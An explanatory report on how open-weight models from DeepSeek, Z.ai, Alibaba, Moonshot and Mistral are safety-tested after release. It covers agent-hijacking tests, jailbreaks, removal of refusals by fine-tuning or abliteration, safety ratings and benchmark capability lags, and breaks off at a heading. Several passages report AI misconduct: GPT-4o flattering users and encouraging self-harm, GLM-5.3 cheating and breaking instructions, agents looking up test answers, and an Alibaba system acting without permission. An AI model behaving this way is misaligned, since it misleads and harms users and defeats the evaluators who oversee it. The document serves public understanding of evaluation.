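# Outside evaluation of AI developers that do little safety testing before release

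## How a model comes to be tested only after its release

Some companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, and let outsiders test it too. Others publish little or no safety testing before release, and often put the model itself online for anyone to download. Most public knowledge of the risks of these less-tested models comes from government institutes, security firms, rival developers, non-profits and academics, who nearly always start testing only after release.

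Most of the developers concerned are Chinese. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems on a smaller budget. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, builds the Kimi models. Z.ai makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that others had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European company of this kind.

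### From training to release

A developer first trains a neural network on text. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model processes whatever a user types. The result is called a base model. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on narrower sets of examples so that it follows instructions, writes code or operates software tools. Fine-tuning usually also trains the model to decline some requests.

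In a hosted release, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the weights to a public site, most often Hugging Face, and anyone can download, run and alter them. People often call such models open source, though most come without the training data and code. Some companies, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, offer hosted access to models whose weights anyone can also download.

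The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A company can make an open-weight model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but it cannot reach the copies that people already hold. Testing after release worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI could still act on the finding.

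Repairs face the same obstacle, because a fix to open weights helps only where users choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so at least one of the developers concerned accepts the problem in print.

Open release still has benefits. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, lists private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, a dependable base that no provider can change or retire, and safety research that needs the weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists what a developer permanently loses, which includes the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and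 withdraw the model. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits misuse, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

Every downloaded copy of a model includes its model-level safeguards, which are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a provider runs around a hosted model, such as a classifier that blocks certain questions about pathogens or a ban on a customer who keeps asking them. A self-hosted copy has no system-level safeguards unless its user adds them, and even if the developer supplies filters with the weights, the user can trivially switch them off. Model-level safeguards last somewhat longer, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning or by abliteration,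 an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

### What a safety evaluation measures

In a safety evaluation, a tester chooses tasks or prompts related to a possible harm, runs the model on them under fixed conditions, and scores its outputs. If the tasks and scoring are standardized so that different models can be given the same test, the evaluation is called a benchmark. The tester may measure what the model can do, what it will refuse, how well it resists attack, or how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

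Capability tests, such as Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measure what a model can do. In ExploitBench, the tester gives the model a flawed build of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that repairs the flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark includes 41 flaws, and the model earns credit for milestones that range from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing.

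For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 hacking requests, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for real attack code but state no malicious purpose, and it never refused. Its training had apparently taught it to recognise bad intentions in the wording of a request, but not to refuse dangerous work when no such intention is stated.

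Some tests measure how well a model resists attacks. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model answers something it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, a third party attacks the user through the model. CAISI tests for hijacking by having the model work as an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide instructions in that material and check whether the agent follows them. They use some publicly known attacks, and an automated system searches for others that work on the particular model. A company deciding whether to let a model read its email would probably care more about this result than about jailbreak results.

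A model may also do things that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task, breaking an instruction or slanting an answer towards a government's preferred account. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular recorded instruction violations by a later Z.ai model during tests. By contrast, the UK government says that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the tests behind UK AISI's first report on AI trends. Such a result is hard to interpret, because the testers may not have come across the circumstances that trigger the behaviour.

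Refusals also make a model's skill harder to measure. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, however skilled it is, so a tester measuring skill has to get past the refusals. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, UK AISI tried again a few times. With a well-guarded hosted model, the tester usually needs the developer's help.

### Two routes to an outside test

On the early-access route, the developer tests its own model and gives outsiders access to it before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that CAISI made in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release.

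Once a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can download them like anyone else. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Without needing Z.ai's permission, CAISI took the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers, and completed its assessment on 8 July.

Early access mainly gives the developer time to respond if testers find something alarming, by retraining the model, adding a filter or postponing the launch. The developer can also supply a version of a closed model without its system-level safeguards, which outsiders cannot make themselves. CAISI used such versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for its capability comparisons. The developer's staff also know how to get the best results from their own system. But early access makes testers dependent on the developer. The agreements are voluntary, so a tester who hopes to be invited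 again has some reason to be tactful, although this concern about incentives is not evidence that any tester has been lenient.

Testers who get a model only when it is released have to work out the setup themselves. CAISI had to infer which compressed version of GLM-5.2 its developer, Z.ai, was serving to customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai. Scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without it, so a tester who overlooked the prompt would have underrated the model. UK AISI thinks its figures for open-weight models are probably slightly too low because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

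In exchange, the downloader gets the whole model. Researchers can keep confidential test questions off the developer's servers. They can also examine the model's inner workings, retrain it, and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. But CAISI left the model-level safeguards in place on every model it tested, and it describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It also did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API, and it warns that doing so might give different results, especially on safeguards and security.

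A developer can test an open-weight model before releasing it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it studied how well the model would withstand tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives one result: on questions about hands-on biological know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed OpenAI model. Models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released performed comparably.

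Some releases fall between the two routes. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks of safety work while selected security partners tried the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Testing the hosted service instead of the weights limited the agencies to a selection of their tests, and they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which left a wide margin of error.

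### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it its present role in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed on its website include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating risks to national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list does not include any power to block a release.

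CAISI's work on Chinese models stems from the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which instructs it to research frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of how far they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. A separate passage calls for assessments of security flaws, possible backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and the capabilities of adversaries' AI, but doesn't mention publishing them. When CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it cited a general instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. On a strict reading of the plan, though, CAISI publishes its findings on hacking and hijacking largely by choice, and a future leadership could presumably stop.

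UK AISI, founded in 2023, tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with companies to fix weaknesses before models come into wide use. Outside government, competing developers and security firms such as Irregular run their own tests. For example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues examined Z.ai's model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Academics contribute benchmarks such as ExploitBench, and non-profits such as Epoch AI track how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

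All of these testers are independent of the developer, but they may still have their own interests in the results. Anthropic sells a rival product, and in the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Such motives are a reason to check whether testers with different interests agree, and sometimes they do. CAISI and UK AISI, using largely different tests, each judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be about level with those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, although UK AISI found GLM-5.2 weaker on longer simulated attacks.

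Testing a model whose weights are already public cannot reveal its risks before release. It might still reveal them in time to matter if it does so before a company builds the model into its products, or before attackers learn to use it well. Some warning may also come from tests of other models. The Action Plan treats the risks of American frontier models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will have later, and UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare.

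## What these developers test and disclose before release

The claim that these companies do little safety testing is based mainly on their own documents. A developer usually describes a new model in a model card, a short document that accompanies the release, or in a longer technical report. American companies often call theirs a system card. If a document gives no results for some danger, the developer may not have tested for it or may have kept the results private. The documents rarely show which, but survey answers, a journal article and Chinese law help in some cases.

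### What the documents report

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute reviewed nine developers' documents for what each reported about dangerous capabilities in its flagship model. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so Z.ai's entry covers GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. The index does not include Moonshot AI. The table below adds GLM-5.3, based on Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), and includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison. Scheming, in the fourth column, means that a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it.

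| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Automated AI research and scheming | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | No public mention |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | One benchmark score | Nothing reported | None commissioned |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | No public mention |
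| Mistral Large 3 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | No public mention |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Nothing reported | Three benchmark scores | Nothing reported | Selected partners, no findings in the card |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Results reported | Results reported | Results reported | CAISI, UK AISI and private testers |

OpenAI's entry includes the kind of detail that the others leave out. The company tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished questions about virology laboratory work and on 15 simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. Based on the results, OpenAI decided to treat the model as "High" capability in biology and hacking but below "Critical".

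GLM-5's single score was 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute did not count this score as risk assessment. That seems a little strict, since a hacking score is informative whatever the developer's reason for publishing it. But readers can't tell from a score alone what result would have worried Z.ai or what the company would have done about it.

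The index's reviewers credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developer's intentions, but the evidence sheet lists nothing on scheming or misalignment for Qwen 3.5 Max. The reviewers may have been referring to an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, which they thought the company had handled properly.

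The clearest finding on refusals and resistance to attack comes from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which compared CAISI's own results with whatever Z.ai had reported in each area. CAISI found no results from Z.ai on hacking skill, agent hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai reported plenty about coding, where it called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

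Z.ai has since begun publishing hacking scores. The *GLM-5.3* card reports them for both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, including 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured 21.4 per cent. The two used somewhat different setups, and the similar results are a modest reason to trust Z.ai's hacking scores. The card still has no results on refusals, jailbreaks, agent hijacking or biology.

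Z.ai also published hacking results for a competitor's model. It ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-development tasks, and reported that the model completed 36 in two hours and 70 in six. Anyone assessing Kimi K3 can compare these results with the preliminary findings from UK AISI and CAISI, although Z.ai had an interest in its own model scoring higher.

### Untested or undisclosed

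Z.ai answered the survey that the Future of Life Institute sent in April 2026, but the other three less forthcoming open-weight developers in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, did not. Z.ai said the version of GLM-5 it released was the same one that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations. By that account, the company ran safety evaluations but published no details of them.

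Z.ai's other survey answers suggest that its testing probably concentrated on the work of its Safety Center. The company said the center has more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks, on classifiers that catch unsafe content and on controls for its online service. Z.ai had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The institute cannot verify these answers, and a company has an incentive to present itself well in a survey. Even so, it is more accurate to say that Z.ai did testing of unknown depth than that it did none.

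DeepSeek has shown that it can run and publish safety tests. Its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, evaluated how the model handled harmful requests and jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the model was used with a separate risk-control system. It also warned that a jailbreak could get the model to produce plans for making explosives, and that further fine-tuning could weaken a public model's protections.

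This disclosure was fairly candid, but the paper came out eight months after R1's release. The better rating also depended on system-level safeguards, which are not included with downloaded copies of the model. The evaluation focused mainly on which requests R1 would comply with, and much less on how much it could help an attacker. The index lists no tests of dangerous capabilities for V4, DeepSeek's flagship in 2026.

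Mistral is the hardest case to judge. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations on models that pose a systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. They also agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for these models, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable after a reasonable effort.

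But signatories report to the EU's AI Office, and the code asks them to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral could therefore have tested Large 3 thoroughly without publishing any results, or it could have done very little testing. It could easily have clarified this in the institute's survey.

China requires some testing before release. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public must file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment before launch. The rules also cover what a model should refuse. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out a method for the assessment and is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance. A company that breaks the underlying laws can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, or have its service suspended.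 So DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have presumably all tested refusals for their Chinese services and given the results to a regulator instead of the public.

These duties do not cover most of the dangers in the table. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI. A Chinese developer can therefore follow every binding rule without checking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. A draft Shanghai standard lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as high-risk capabilities, but it requires developers to evaluate only the hacking risks.

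These developers very likely test whether their models refuse harmful requests, and at least one, Z.ai, tests hacking skill, so the premise that they do little safety testing is too broad. But there is almost no public evidence that any of them tests whether its models would help with biological weapons or scheme, and outsiders can't tell how good the private tests are.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

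Z.ai departed from its usual practice in August 2026. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a select group of launch partners would use the model first. Z.ai promised to widen the group "through a consistent and responsible process" and to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme. The plan resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, so that they could fix their software.

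The delay was due to the model's hacking skill. By Z.ai's own scores, the model was close to the leading American models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting flaws. The *GLM-5.3* card describes this skill as "emergent" and reports that it grew faster than the company expected. Axios, however, reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts may be true, though "emergent" makes the result sound more accidental than it was. The card reports the largest gains in exploiting flaws, and practice at finding flaws could have improved that skill more than Z.ai expected.

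Z.ai said it had set up systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights, and critics told Reuters that such safeguards become harder to enforce after an open release.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Z.ai had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced hacking skills. The licence lets people run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and use it commercially. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual turnover above 10 billion dollars that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. That requirement might affect a large cloud company, but it would not stop a criminal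 group, which is unlikely to follow the licence anyway.

Trusted access also became much less effective that evening, because anyone with enough computing power could now run the model outside Z.ai's servers. The card mentions no separate public version with weaker hacking skills. Its page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Around the same time, Z.ai appears to have been less cautious with a smaller model than with its flagship. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ox Alpha, a popular model of undisclosed origin, was GLM-5.3 Flash. People had been using it on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was the developer. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on users.

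Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing open weights before. He took it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models.

Two weeks is comparable to what OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported. Both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to their flagship model before release was between two and three weeks. Both companies also tested extensively themselves and published at least a summary of what the outside testers found. By comparison, Z.ai's release mainly lacked a published account of the work.

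The card does not name the partners, describe what they found, or mention any change that Z.ai made during the fortnight. It also does not mention any result that would have led the company to wait longer. Without a stated criterion for release, outsiders cannot tell whether GLM-5.3 could have failed the assessment. A month before the launch, the Future of Life Institute had urged Z.ai to publish a full safety framework, where a developer would normally set such criteria.

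Other critics objected to the release itself. DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded at the end of September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other people can repeat the tests behind this complaint.

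### How the ratings are made

The AI Safety Index also uses its evidence to grade developers from A to F. Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the July 2026 edition, a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral ranked last of the nine developers. All four got an F for risk assessment, the part of the index that covers testing. Elon Musk's American company xAI also failed overall.

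The Future of Life Institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gives it to seven outside experts in AI and its governance. Each expert gives companies a letter grade in the areas he or she knows and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the areas for an overall score. With so few graders and no fixed weights, a difference as small as the one between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 isn't meaningful.

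The main weakness is that the experts can grade only the evidence they see. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, but its grading scale has no mark for "unknown". For risk assessment, the guide defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." An empty entry in an evidence sheet establishes neither. In effect, the index treats a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing the same as one that never tests.

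Developers that answer the survey can get credit for measures that have little to do with open weights. The index praises Z.ai's arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai reported that it can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but this would help only users of the hosted service.

The index's "current harms" area depends less on disclosure than other areas because it draws on safety benchmarks that universities and non-profits run on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- in this area, just below the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all disclosed little, but their grades ranged from C- to F. This suggests that how little a company discloses is an unreliable guide to how its models behave, though the comparison is rough because the area also covers privacy,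 military use and past incidents.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which set out what risks a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published none by the time of the index, so SaferAI has almost nothing to rate for them, although it has separately tested the model GLM-5.2. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two organisations adds little confirmation.

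The top companies, against which the less forthcoming developers are measured, still set a fairly low standard. The index found that none of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. None had run a controlled trial to see how much its current flagship model helps people to cause harm, and OpenAI's outside testers finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely.

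### The developers' reasons

Small size is the most obvious excuse for doing little safety testing. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and a safety team of a dozen or so people could easily spend all its time on the hosted product. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence calls the company's commercial footing "completely unsustainable" in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

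Cost does not explain why Z.ai's GLM-5.3 card has no refusal results. Investors valued the company at about 65 billion dollars in July 2026, and it ran hundreds of hacking tasks from ExploitGym on its own model and two competitors' models. CAISI's test of hacking refusals used just 30 requests. Cost is an even weaker excuse for Alibaba, one of China's largest companies.

The Chinese developers can also argue that they answer to a regulator. They file their assessments with the state, whereas US companies make voluntary commitments and publish documents partly because the law has required so little of them. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this difference may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments, and it gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese rules so that they could take it into account. Some reviewers still considered it "complete passivity" to leave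 highly advanced AI to the government. Their criticism has some merit, because China's binding national rules do not cover the most serious risks.

Z.ai also told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, and that it has not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and many uncertainties remain. Most developers could give the same reason, but several have published their plans.

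The argument from openness is more substantial. Z.ai contends that strong defensive tools should be available to open-source maintainers and small security teams, not just to partners that a few American companies choose. According to eWeek, Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after guardrails stopped American models from helping.

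Open weights also let anyone test the model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of its release. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can check a developer's claims, but a weak reason to keep test results private. Outsiders cannot learn from the weights which tests the developer ran before release, what it found or what it decided to change. Only the developer can supply that information, and publishing it would take very little effort.

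## Government benchmark tests of general ability

Developers that publish nothing about biological weapons or scheming still publish scores for coding, mathematics and science, and outsiders can check those scores by rerunning the tests. CAISI has done this for a series of Chinese models since 2025. The tests show which older closed model a new open-weight model resembles, which gives a rough idea of what else the new model might be able to do, but they do not measure danger directly. CAISI usually expresses the result as a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and that of a later model that performs equally well.

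### How CAISI sets up a test

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro by running the weights on its own servers, as it later did with GLM-5.2. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and set the model's reasoning to the maximum. It checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong.

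*How far behind are open models* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, points out that testers with confidential questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. If the host is badly configured, a model can score slightly below its true ability without anyone noticing. CAISI mostly avoids this problem.

An agent can often do better by working longer, so CAISI gives every model the same simple agent software and the same budget. It measures the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each token the model writes counts as 1. Each token it reads counts as 0.25 the first time and 0.02 each time it is reread. Rereading adds up because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read a million for the first time, and made nine million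 repeat readings would use 300,000 + 250,000 + 180,000 = 730,000 weighted tokens. That is within the limit of one million on PortBench, where the model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language, but over the limit of 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, where it repairs reported faults in popular software.

CAISI combines public benchmarks with held-out ones, whose questions are unpublished. Once questions are on the internet, a developer may train on them by accident or on purpose, and this contamination raises the model's score without making it more capable. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had done this three times and OpenAI's o3 once, so the problem can inflate American scores too. It found no such case for DeepSeek's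 R1 models.

### The 2025 assessments

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

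In December, CAISI (2025) published scores for many of the same models in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap between DeepSeek's V3.1 and Opus 4 depended heavily on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent and Opus 4 scored 90.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software tasks, V3.1 scored 54.8 per cent and Opus 4 scored 66.7. DeepSeek was improving quickly on that test, though, since its earlier model R1 had scored only 25.4 per cent.

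Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, and CAISI called it a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 56.2 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 63.0 per cent for GPT-5. But on SMT 2025, a set of 58 advanced high-school problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, it scored 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8. Because both models solved more than nine in ten of these problems, the test had little room to show a difference between them, and a reader who saw only its results would have concluded that Moonshot had caught up.

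### Putting many tests on one scale

For V4 Pro, CAISI added a single score for overall ability. It calculated the score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses a table of exam results to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. A plain average would not have compared the models fairly, because different models had taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others.

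Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities (θ) and task difficulties (δ) that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each subject area and to each benchmark within an area. If p is the probability that a model solves a task, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. The ratio of two models' odds on the same task is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

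CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task (a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400)). GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are 1 to 14, so V4 Pro solves it about 7 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 per cent of the time, V4 Pro solves it about 88 per cent of the time.

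The gap between the two models' benchmark scores looks much smaller than a 14-fold difference in odds. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, a difference in odds of only about 4.5-fold. Part of the reason is that benchmarks mix tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves the three tasks in a test 99, 50 and 1 per cent of the time. If its odds of success are 14 times V4 Pro's on every task, V4 Pro would solve them about 88, 7 and 0.1 per cent of the time. The average scores would then be 50 and 31 per cent.

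CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a strong assumption when a model is good at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. Lambert (2026) similarly objects, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single "distance" hides which abilities the models have.

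### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table gives the percentage scores, along with those CAISI reported for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. A dash means CAISI gave no figure.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
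|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| FrontierScience (science, public) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
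| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics, public) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics, public) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 | – |

To measure the lag, CAISI plots each model's overall score against its release date and fits one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The American line reaches V4 Pro's score around August 2025, roughly eight months before V4 Pro's release. OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well as V4 Pro, that month. CAISI finds that American models have tended to lead Chinese ones by about eight months.

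If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, the leading American models gained 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. The margin covers the noise in this set of results but not the choice of benchmarks, which can change the estimate by months.

### Why the developer's scores looked better

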